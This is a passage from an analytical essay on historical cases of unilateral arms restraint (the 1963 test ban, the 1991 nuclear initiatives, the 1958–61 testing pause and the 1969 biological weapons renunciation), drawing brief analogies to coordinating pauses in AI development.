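In passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, Etzioni blames Washington for the slowdown in the exchange. He writes that the administration felt public hopes for further measures were running too high, that allies, above all West Germany, objected "more and more bitterly", and that an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so the Americans had to respond or spoil the mood, and they risked losing control of the process. If Etzioni is right, the Soviet Union offered more than the United States wanted to match, whereas most worries about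 GRIT concern a rival that takes a concession and gives nothing back.

The argument that Kennedy's pause produced the test ban is weakest where it infers cause from dates. Two governments with dozens of disputes make moves of some kind every week, so a reader sympathetic to the argument can usually find one that looks like a response. It helps to ask what was already happening before each step.

| Step | Date in 1963 | What came before it |
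|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests | 10 June | Neither superpower had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962 |
| Soviet consent to UN observers in Yemen | Within days of the speech | Moscow had raised its objection only on 8 June |
| Soviet halt to bomber production | 15 June | Both countries were moving from bombers to missiles |
| Hotline agreement | 20 June | Kennedy's speech already mentioned the arrangement as a proposal |
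| Test ban treaty | 5 August | The United States had proposed a ban without underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962 |
| American wheat sale | 9 October | The Soviet harvest had failed |
| UN resolution on weapons in orbit | 17 October | Neither side had put such weapons there |

The timing of the Soviet concession on Yemen is weak evidence that Kennedy's speech prompted it. The New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Russian Proposals On Peace-Keeping* that on the Saturday before the speech, Moscow had suddenly demanded that the Security Council first review the whole question of the UN observer mission to Yemen. By 13 June, according to the same newspaper's *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* (1963), the Soviet Union had decided not to object to the mission, because the observers might hamper further hostile operations against Yemen. The concession therefore removed an obstacle that Moscow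 had raised less than a week earlier, and the reason Moscow gave had nothing to do with Kennedy.

Etzioni can still reasonably reply that old proposals can stall for years, yet several moved in the same two weeks, and the speech may have given governments a reason to act then. But the decision to hold talks in Moscow came before the speech. Khrushchev's policy had therefore already changed in some way, and that change could explain the later steps as well as the speech could.

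Kennedy's pledge also can't have started the Soviet testing pause. Bunn writes that the Soviets "too, paused nuclear testing" without formally announcing it, but their pause was already more than five months old when Kennedy made the pledge. The pledge may have helped prolong it.

### Was Kennedy following Osgood?

Bunn says in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and in his 2023 article that the initiative drew on Osgood's ideas. The archival evidence is weaker than these claims suggest. Bidgood found the book listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, and one listing describes it as a copy sent by a Harvey Sanford of Ann Arbor, Michigan. A copy therefore reached the White House, but people often send books to presidents, so this doesn't show that Kennedy read it.

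McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, remembered things differently. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, he said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech itself. Bundy could have forgotten, or not known what the president had read. His second point matters more. Kennedy could have followed GRIT without having heard of it, but the method requires a planned series of steps, with the size of each depending on the other side's last response. If Kennedy had no series in mind, the summer of 1963 tested only one announced step and a well-written speech.

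The speech did at least share one practical advantage with GRIT. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, Kennedy and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, kept it from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case they tried to block it. A president could make a pledge this way but couldn't get a treaty through the Senate, and the generals won concessions when Kennedy tried.

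### Why the ban stopped at the ground

A nuclear explosion in the open air is very hard to hide, and a rival government can detect it without entering the country's territory. The explosion throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and the wind carries some of it across borders, where another country's aircraft can collect it on filters. The blast also sends out a burst of electromagnetic energy and a pressure wave that sensitive instruments can pick up far away.

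If the shaft is deep enough and well sealed, an underground nuclear explosion leaves its debris in the rock and sends out mainly a tremor. Seismographs can record the tremor from a great distance, but the Soviet Union had many earthquakes, and scientists in 1963 couldn't always tell a small test from a small earthquake.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system could do. According to the National Security Archive, they concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. That data turned out to be wrong, but it hardened the American position during the talks.

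Only an on-site inspection could settle whether a doubtful tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear test, and the two sides argued for years about how many inspections to allow. The Americans first asked for 20 a year, to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. They later treated 8 to 10 inspections as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5 if the arrangements were right. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew that offer in late 1961, and went back to offering two or three at the end of 1962.

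By then the two sides were close enough on the number of inspections to make the failure look silly. But Khrushchev hated the idea of inspectors. He accused Western scientists of trying to bring in spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position," so he had a reason to keep them out even if he never intended to cheat. Many American officials wanted inspections partly because they would open up Soviet society.

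The treaty got round this by banning only the tests each side could monitor from its own territory. Article I, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1964), prohibits any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It bans explosions elsewhere only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that sets them off, which a neighbouring state can check with air filters. The article also leaves room for a later treaty banning all tests, including underground ones.

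Moscow had resisted this compromise for years. According to James Goodby, a former American diplomat writing for the Hoover Institution, one reason was that the Soviets thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. Both sides also saw that other countries could develop a bomb by testing underground, so the treaty would do less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The West had sometimes suggested a moratorium on atmospheric tests while negotiators worked out how to verify a ban on the rest. Kennedy's pledge was therefore a familiar Western idea, but he made it without waiting for Soviet agreement.

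Kennedy's choice of pledge fits Osgood's advice to pick steps that a rival can check, which is one of the better lessons of 1963. If he had promised to halt underground tests, Moscow would have had to take his word about smaller tests. Because he pledged to halt atmospheric tests instead, Soviet scientists could check whether he kept his promise.

### Other reasons for a treaty

The missile crisis of October 1962 is the most common rival explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations article credits it with shifting Kennedy's fear from Soviet superiority to nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that public opinion alone would probably not have produced the treaty, and points to the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's desperation to escape the cost of the arms race and raise living standards at home.

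The Cuban missile crisis probably explains much of why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted an agreement, but it explains less about the timing. The crisis ended in October 1962, the inspection talks failed again that winter, and Khrushchev still rejected a limited ban out of hand until late spring 1963.

The last stage of the negotiation was short because the earlier stages had been long. By July 1963 diplomats had been discussing tests for nearly a decade, and the Americans had been offering a partial ban since 1959. Kennedy needed Khrushchev to accept an idea he had repeatedly turned down, not to consider a new one. The 1963 case is therefore a poor guide to what a unilateral step can do where nobody has negotiated before, which is mostly the situation with limits on AI development.

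Private messages also mattered. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace activist, carried messages between Washington and Moscow and met Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963. Khrushchev complained that the Americans had led him to believe three inspections would be enough and had then asked for more. Cousins wrote to Kennedy urging a speech that would "create a whole new context for the pursuit of peace", and Sorensen used a draft by Cousins when he wrote the speech. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) studies his part in what its full title calls the breakthrough.

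Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev also wrote to each other secretly, and Bunn notes that Kennedy's team consulted the Soviets informally before the speech. In the speech, Kennedy then told the public on both sides what the leaders were already telling each other. The National Security Archive credits the secret messages and the speech together with breaking the ice. This sequence is closer to the advice of Bidgood and Revill, who tell an initiator to talk to the rival privately before announcing anything, than to a lone gesture overcoming mistrust.

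The Sino-Soviet split is the rival explanation that best fits the timing. The Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly by 1963, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at about the same time as the test ban talks. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China as the only nation refusing to cooperate on such an emotional subject, and the Chinese believed this too. If this was Khrushchev's motive, he had good reason to accept a limited ban that summer regardless of what Kennedy had said in June.

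Kennedy also had China in mind. His advisers hoped that a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop work on a bomb, and they considered joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme if that failed. Khrushchev also had reason to embarrass Beijing, but when Harriman raised this in Moscow, Khrushchev wouldn't commit himself and argued that the Chinese would become more restrained once they had nuclear weapons.

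The German question may have mattered as much to Moscow. The Soviets feared that West Germany would get its own nuclear weapons, or a share in the joint sea-based force that Washington had proposed to its European allies. A test ban that West Germany joined would make an independent German bomb harder to develop. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, place the "little détente" of 1963 in this wider context. As the superpowers approached a nuclear stalemate, they became more willing to accept the existing order as the basis for their relations, while their allies grew harder to manage. Wenger and Suri argue that the usual focus on Washington and Moscow alone misses much of this.

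Finally, the pledge required the United States to give up little. The two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, after the Soviet Union ended an earlier moratorium. American scientists had plenty of new results to study, and they could go on testing underground. Clinton St. Quarterly, which is sympathetic to initiatives, concedes that neither side gave up anything in 1963 that would rule out its future options.

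The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have disagreed that the pause gave up nothing, since in April 1963 they had argued that only energetic testing in every environment could achieve or maintain American superiority. Still, a hostile government could easily have made the same pledge for a few months, so Khrushchev could learn little about American intentions from the pledge alone. He may have learned more from the speech in which Kennedy announced it. After two years of warning about Soviet danger, Kennedy asked Americans to examine their own part in the Cold War, less than a year after the missile crisis and with an election ahead. That was a political risk, and Khrushchev's recorded praise was for the speech.

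### After the treaty

The treaty worked very well as a measure against radioactive pollution. It ended atmospheric testing by the three governments that negotiated it, and over a hundred countries eventually joined. A study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from tests in the 1950s to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths.

The 1963 treaty did little to slow the arms race. Testing continued underground for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and a treaty banning all tests wasn't ready until 1996. In the second half of the 1960s the United States set off more than 40 underground explosions a year on average. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs had approved the treaty on conditions that covered further testing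 and better means of monitoring the other side, so continued testing was part of the deal that got it ratified.

The restraint applied to the most visible activity, but the laboratories had another way to do nearly the same work. Delaying the public release of an AI model has the same weakness, because the developer can still use the model for research.

France and China refused to sign the treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Kennedy's advisers had hoped the treaty would stop China from getting the bomb, but China exploded its first in October 1964, little more than a year after the treaty. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, had predicted in October 1962 that China would go ahead and that Moscow was unlikely to get the leverage to change its mind. American and Soviet restraint gave France and China no reason to hold back, and each wanted its own weapons partly to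 avoid depending on the two leading powers.

### What the strategy can claim

Most of the rival explanations account for why both governments wanted a treaty. The speech and the pledge may still have affected when they got it, and perhaps whether they got it before the opportunity passed. Kennedy died in November 1963, and Khrushchev lost office in October 1964. A new round of atmospheric tests in June could have wrecked the talks, and the pledge made one less likely. It seems fair to credit Kennedy's initiative with helping to close a deal that both sides had reason to want.

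The 1963 episode doesn't show anyone turning an unwilling rival into a willing one, and an earlier episode suggests that willingness has to be there first. Evangelista examines the disarmament talks of the 1950s in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. The two sides were close to agreeing the main terms by May 1955, but declassified documents indicate that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. The talks failed, and Evangelista argues that the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, the problem that strategies like tit for tat are supposed to solve.

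Better support for Osgood may come from the less famous steps that followed the treaty. Bunn argues that Etzioni, by concentrating on Kennedy, missed initiatives that continued under Lyndon Johnson. The two governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, along with modest withdrawals of troops from the front lines in Central Europe. They did not negotiate these steps in detail, and the steps did not build on years of formal bargaining as the test ban had. Khrushchev called the approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

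The production cuts have weaknesses too. The governments consulted informally before each announcement, and nobody verified the cuts. The American cut was also easy to make, because the country already had more enriched uranium coming than its weapons required. Johnson told Congress in January 1964 that the country shouldn't stockpile arms beyond its needs.

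## Did the 1991 nuclear withdrawals work because they were unilateral?

The 1964 cuts mostly affected material that Washington already had too much of. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev went much further, promising within eight days of each other to withdraw or destroy thousands of finished nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. This is the biggest success that advocates of unilateral restraint can cite. The cuts probably came so fast because they were unilateral, but that explains much less about why both governments were willing to make them. The unilateral form also left outsiders unable to determine exactly what Russia did afterwards.

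### Four announcements in four months

Bush announced the first cuts on television on 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev answered on 5 October. Bush announced more cuts in his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, replied the next day. These four announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms such as artillery shells, land mines and depth charges for use in or near a battle. Strategic weapons are the long-range missiles and bombers that could reach the other side's homeland.

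*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes in detail what each president offered. Susan Koch held senior arms control posts in Washington at the time.

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical | Destroy all: about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 missile warheads in Europe, and 400 more in the United States | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines | Repeats the promise |
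| Air defence warheads | Nothing | Move to central storage and destroy a "portion" | Destroy half |
| Naval tactical | Take all off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half | Take off the same types; destroy "some" | Destroy a third |
| Air-launched tactical | Cancel a planned short-range missile | Withdraw from combat units only if the United States does too | Destroy half |
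| Strategic | Take bombers and older missiles off alert; cancel three programmes | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; retire three more submarines | Stop building two types of bomber and several cruise missiles |

Bush said he would carry out his cuts whatever Moscow did, but he also invited the Soviet Union to take a list of similar steps. Gorbachev took most of them, added a one-year halt to nuclear testing, and promised to go down to 5,000 strategic warheads. That was 1,000 below the ceiling in START, the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Bush had signed in July. In mid-October NATO said it would greatly reduce its stock of nuclear bombs in Europe, from about 1,400 to 700 according to press reports.

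Bush's January announcement dealt only with strategic weapons. He capped the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft, ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of a new submarine warhead, and cancelled a smaller missile. He also offered to scrap the Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each of the other US land-based missiles, and cut US submarine warheads by about a third if Russia scrapped all its land-based missiles with several warheads. This conditional offer led to a treaty, START II, in less than a year.

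### What was coming anyway

Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by 50 percent between December 1990 and December 1994, from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, and that no other cut was so large in so short a time. The initiatives account for only part of that fall. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) reports that Bush said he would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others. (This is George Bunn, a former arms control negotiator, not the Harvard scholar who wrote about Kennedy.) Koch's totals include inactive warheads, so storing a warhead shouldn't have lowered them. If 3,000 is roughly right, Bush's first announcement covers about three in ten of the 10,413 warheads that left the stockpile.

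Some of the remaining reductions may have followed indirectly from the initiatives, as the NATO bomb cuts did. But the period Koch counts starts nine months before Bush's speech and ends the month START took effect, and both governments were already preparing to retire weapons under that treaty. NATO had also been cutting its short-range weapons for a decade. Koch therefore seems to give the initiatives a little too much credit in judging them largely responsible for the reductions.

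Several of the promises covered things that one side had already lost or given up. Earlier that September, the US Senate had voted against funding the three strategic programmes that Bush cancelled. Gorbachev's three submarines were due to be eliminated under START. Koch thinks the Soviet Union could not have sustained 6,000 strategic warheads in any case, and she points out that Soviet bombers weren't routinely on alert, so taking them off alert changed almost nothing. According to a CIA paper of 31 October 1991, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, some of the 503 missiles were already out of action.

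In July 1990 NATO leaders had called for an end to short-range nuclear artillery in Europe, but only under an agreement with Moscow. Bush clearly went further by withdrawing the shells without one. The naval withdrawals were a bigger departure, since Soviet officers had complained for years that the West would not discuss cuts at sea, where it was furthest ahead.

### The coup and a small circle

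On 19 August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it alarmed Washington. Bidgood and Revill quote the scholar Mikhail Tsypkin's view that the coup caused a "loss of civilian control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal". Bush said he didn't believe the danger of a Soviet attack had risen during the coup, but he thought the two countries could do more to handle and dismantle Soviet weapons safely.

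Tactical warheads were the main worry. They were smaller and easier to move than strategic ones, and the Soviet army had spread them across republics that were about to become independent. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* describes how the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The Soviet army had begun removing tactical weapons from most republics before Bush spoke, but it hadn't finished.

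Bush's team prepared the package in about a month and told very few people. The State Department learned of it only at the last moment. NATO allies got letters on the morning of the speech, and Bush then telephoned several leaders, including Gorbachev and Yeltsin. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was unenthusiastic about parts of the package because he and his staff thought tactical weapons based abroad reassured allies. But Koch found that officials could not refuse once Bush had made his intentions obvious.

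The military services were mostly glad to be rid of the weapons. The Navy was already interested in taking nuclear Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships. Several senior officers believed the precise conventional weapons used in the Gulf War could do many jobs that had once required nuclear ones. According to Sokov and Potter, the Joint Chiefs' first draft would have eliminated all tactical naval weapons, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping some Tomahawk warheads in storage. The warheads stayed there until the Obama administration decided to retire them in 2010. Bush also faced a budget deficit of about $200 billion, and allied governments increasingly opposed new short-range missiles on their soil.

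As commander-in-chief, Bush could withdraw weapons without the Senate approval a treaty would have required. Bunn and Holloway add that he could have reversed the withdrawal if the Soviet response had been poor. It stopped being reversible as workers took the warheads apart.

In Moscow, too, a small team from the defence and foreign ministries drew up the reply. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior officials doubted the American offer was genuine and needed persuading. Bidgood and Revill suggest that savings may have helped, citing a Soviet estimate that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. But that estimate is dated 16 October, so it can't have swayed anyone before the speech.

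Koch better explains why the American offer mattered. The other republics might have refused to hand over warheads that would only enlarge Russia's arsenal. They would be more willing if Moscow was going to destroy the warheads and Washington was destroying its own. So Bush's cuts gave Gorbachev an argument to use at home that he couldn't have produced alone.

An American delegation flew to Moscow on 5 October to explain the initiative and press for a good response. Shortly after they landed, the Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's head a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. Koch says the speech went further than the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

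### An idea from Stanford

In 1990 and 1991, just before Bush's withdrawals, a group at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control, including Bunn and Holloway, studied a similar method that they called reciprocal unilateral measures. START had taken about a decade to negotiate, and the group feared that detailed treaties would be too slow now that both sides could cut their arsenals quickly. The two governments would still have to coordinate to keep the balance stable.

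Bunn and Holloway define a reciprocal unilateral measure as an action that one rival takes without a written obligation to the other. The rival may act to reduce tension and start bargaining, to prompt a matching action, or to cut military effort without losing security. Alongside GRIT and tit for tat, they describe a third strategy, conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator announces exactly what it wants in return and acts only if it gets it. For example, a president might offer to take 100 warheads off missiles if the other side removes 100 of its own.

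Their review of Cold War cases is a problem for advocates of GRIT, because nearly all the measures that drew a response between 1957 and 1972 were conditional, and secret talks seem to have come before the successful ones of the 1960s. They suggest that conditions protect a leader from domestic critics and that private contact reduces the risk of getting no response. They treat the Bush withdrawals as an exception, a "GRIT-like" step that invited reciprocation without requiring it.

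The resemblance to GRIT is limited, though, because Bush began by giving up whole categories of weapons instead of starting small. He could do this because he didn't much mind if Moscow did nothing.

Bunn and Holloway wanted treaties to follow these measures and record what the two sides had done, as the Outer Space Treaty did for earlier restraint on putting weapons in orbit. The treaties would include agreed definitions and inspections. In October 1991 Gorbachev offered to negotiate a binding, verifiable treaty of this kind on tactical weapons, but Sokov and Potter report that the United States wasn't prepared to negotiate one. The Soviet Union broke up soon afterwards.

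### "Central storage" and other disputes

Both presidents had promised to move some weapons to "central storage", but the two sides had not agreed what that meant. The Americans took it to mean sites far from the bases that housed the missiles, ships and aircraft. The Russians included any store under the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the defence ministry that guards nuclear warheads, and some of those stores were at naval bases. A Russian warhead could therefore be in central storage close to the ships that might carry it. In 2007 the head of the directorate, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia no longer kept tactical weapons at sea but could put them back if necessary.

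The announcements also lacked starting numbers. Gorbachev promised to destroy "some" naval warheads, and Yeltsin gave fractions of totals that Moscow never published. Outside estimates of the results differ widely. Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with cutting at least 25,000 tactical weapons on the two sides together, while NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, says perhaps 17,000 left service. Bush and Gorbachev saved time in 1991 by skipping definitions and starting figures, which had taken up most of the negotiators' time in the talks on conventional forces in Europe.

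At first the two governments exchanged detailed progress reports. The Russian reports gradually became less informative, and then the exchange stopped. From 1997 they compared percentages through a NATO-Russia council, but that ended after the Kosovo war in 1999.

Both countries finished late. The United States had planned to complete its cuts by 1998 but finished in 2003, apparently because it could dismantle only a limited number of warheads a year. Russia missed its 2000 deadline. In 2004 its diplomats said it had reduced Soviet tactical weapons by 75 percent and had almost finished. Six months later the foreign ministry called the initiatives a gesture of "goodwill", not an obligation. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that cuts in the last remaining category were complete, and that 75 percent was more than the 64 percent Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia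 probably finished two or three years after declaring itself free of the commitment.

The 75 percent figure means little without a starting number, and it is unclear what Russia counted as a reduction. A November 1991 CIA assessment, in the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, estimated that Gorbachev's promises would cover almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads. This included both warheads he would destroy, which were more than half the inventory, and warheads he would only move into storage. If Russia later counted the same way, it did only what Gorbachev had promised, but if it counted only destroyed warheads, it went well beyond his promises.

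The U.S. government has not settled on one view either. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department's annual compliance review had found that Russia was not keeping all its commitments and no longer felt bound to eliminate nuclear warheads for its ground forces. Two years later, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the department found Russia in compliance. The two reviews came from different administrations, and neither could rely on inspections. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has no chapter on the initiatives between those on New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where earlier editions had one.

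Russia said in February 2018 that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". The statement surprised Sokov and Potter, who saw no particular reason for it. Koch wrote later that year that Russia apparently no longer regarded the initiatives as a firm commitment, and that many Russian officials reportedly saw them as a reminder of a time when their country was weak.

No treaty has limited tactical nuclear weapons. Russia still had many after the cuts. Independent estimates put its usable warheads at about 2,000 in the early 2000s, and one put them at 1,000 in 2012. Russia has also built missiles such as the Iskander that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an observer can't tell which from the missile alone. New START, which covered long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

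### Had the Cold War already ended?

By September 1991 the Berlin Wall had been down for nearly two years and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Washington and Moscow had jointly called for an arms embargo on Iraq when it invaded Kuwait, and they had just signed START. Bunn and Holloway accept that tensions had already fallen greatly before Bush announced his initiatives. Osgood designed GRIT to make a hostile government less hostile, and by 1991 that had largely happened. Gorbachev may have caused much of that change himself through earlier unilateral steps, especially the cut of 500,000 troops he announced in 1988. The National Security Archive (2016) says that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before.

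The outcome of the four announcements also suggests that each side cut mainly what it was ready to cut alone. Gorbachev offered to withdraw air-launched tactical weapons from combat units, and to eliminate all naval ones, if the United States did the same. It did neither. Yeltsin proposed several reciprocal steps, such as ending submarine patrols, and the United States accepted none of them. The unconditional cuts mostly went ahead. If the exchange had built trust as Osgood described, one might expect the later, harder requests to have done better than the early ones, but they failed too.

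The best argument for acting unilaterally is that time was short. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, less than 12 weeks after his speech, and no treaty on tactical weapons could have been ready by then. Supporters of a treaty can point out that the two governments could negotiate quickly when they wanted to, since START II took less than a year. But START II never came into force, while the unverified promises of 1991 led to the destruction of thousands of warheads. Sokov and Potter judge the initiatives a success for this reason, though they would have preferred Gorbachev's treaty as well.

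Every official Koch interviewed for the study behind her paper also called the initiatives a success. They reasoned that the United States had been completely willing to act alone, so even an incomplete Russian response was a bonus. But these officials had worked on the policy, and by that standard it could hardly have failed. Their reasoning also shows how little the United States depended on reciprocation. The case is good evidence that a leader can act quickly without a treaty, but weaker evidence that acting first changes what a rival wants.

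The unilateral method can reasonably be credited with the speed of the withdrawals and some of the Soviet cuts, because Bush's offer helped Gorbachev persuade sceptics and may have reassured the republics. It doesn't explain why the American military wanted fewer tactical weapons or why the Soviet Union couldn't afford its arsenal.

### Conditions that made it easy

Both governments feared losing control of Soviet warheads. A warhead that went missing in the Caucasus would threaten Moscow at least as much as Washington, so the Soviet Union gained by securing its warheads whatever the Americans did. This made restraint much easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, and easier even than in an assurance game, because neither side needed much confidence in the other. AI developers who fear losing control of their own models might be in a similar position, but only if they think slowing down would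 reduce the danger even if their rivals don't slow down.

Both sides also had weapons they could give up easily. By 1991 the Soviet Union had finished its latest modernisation programme and the United States had nearly finished its own. The US Army's nuclear shells had lost most of their purpose when Soviet forces began leaving Central Europe. A company that holds back its newest AI model makes a far harder concession, because it gives up the product it most wants to use.

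The presidents had enough authority to act before opponents could organise. Bush's authority was legal and secure. Gorbachev was losing power by the week, and the CIA doubted that he could fully carry out his promises. His defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to scrap all the Soviet Union's nuclear bombers. But Gorbachev could still give the armed forces orders on tactical weapons, and the army wanted to bring them home.

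Later American presidents tried the method when these conditions were weaker. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that he would cut the American arsenal by two-thirds, and cited his father's initiatives as a reason to skip a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a binding treaty, and the two signed a very short one in 2002. Many Russian experts now regard even that treaty as an unnecessary concession. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to seek talks on verifiable reductions in tactical weapons, which Koch reads as opposition to another round of informal cuts.

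In January 2013 Barack Obama proposed that the United States and Russia cut their strategic warheads by about a third, to 1,000 each, through a joint declaration that wouldn't need Senate approval. Russia refused to discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, which by then worried it more than the cost of its own warheads.

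## Initiatives that were ignored, abandoned or secretly violated

Russia's refusal of Obama's offer was not unusual. Rivals answered the initiatives of 1963 and 1991 within days, but in other cases a rival ignored the offer, ended a shared pause with almost no warning, or signed a treaty and secretly broke it. Bidgood and Revill deserve credit for examining not only the withdrawals of 1991 but also two less clear-cut cases, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and Gorbachev's nuclear testing moratorium of 1985.

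### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries went ahead with their planned tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. All three governments hurried to finish more tests before the talks, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November. After that, none of the three tested for almost three years.

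No agreement bound the countries that had paused nuclear testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, although he promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would resume only if the West did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, about two weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Soviet scientists set off the first weapon on 1 September and more than 50 by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks, but it wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

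A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been getting ready while the diplomats were still talking in Geneva. American instruments easily detected the explosions, but the pause did not cover preparations. A side that has prepared therefore gains an advantage by ending the pause before its rival is ready. An AI developer could similarly use a training pause to collect chips and data for its next run.

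Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. His pledge of June 1963 covered only atmospheric tests, so he had apparently decided that a pause was safe if the other side's violations would be obvious and the United States could respond quickly.

Bidgood and Revill cite Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, who recalled that many of Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Their memory was a little selective, since Eisenhower had already released the United States from its own promise. But a broken pause can evidently make a rival reject the next one 24 years later, when different people are in charge.

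### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He hoped other countries would follow but demanded nothing from them, so this was closer than Kennedy's pledge to what Horowitz called a genuine initiative.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. His scientific advisers had reported that they acted slowly, behaved unpredictably in the field and deteriorated in storage, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The programme was also a political burden, because scientists were petitioning against it, other governments were condemning American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the public had learned of open-air tests of nerve agent. Renouncing biological weapons helped Washington keep its chemical weapons, which it valued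 more.

The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that it might give way, and in March 1971 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The American and Soviet governments published identical drafts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Britain had suggested a separate treaty before Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the superpowers removed much of its draft. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

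Moscow signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s it built a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, called Biopreparat, to work alongside its military laboratories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

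The Soviet government had changed its position in the talks but not its work in the laboratories. American openness seems not to have affected that work. The United States publicized its destruction of the stocks, published more about its research, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site. The minister accepted. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, historians of the Soviet programme whom Bidgood and Revill cite, believe that Soviet intelligence followed all of this. But Sergei Rogov, director of a Russian institute that studies the United States, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them.

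Cheating was easy because vaccine and biological weapons factories can use much the same equipment. Christopher Park, who contributed to the annex of Bidgood and Revill's study, accepts that openness cannot show that a country has no biological weapons programme. He thinks a government that shares its military doctrine and how it trains its troops might still show that it isn't preparing for large-scale use.

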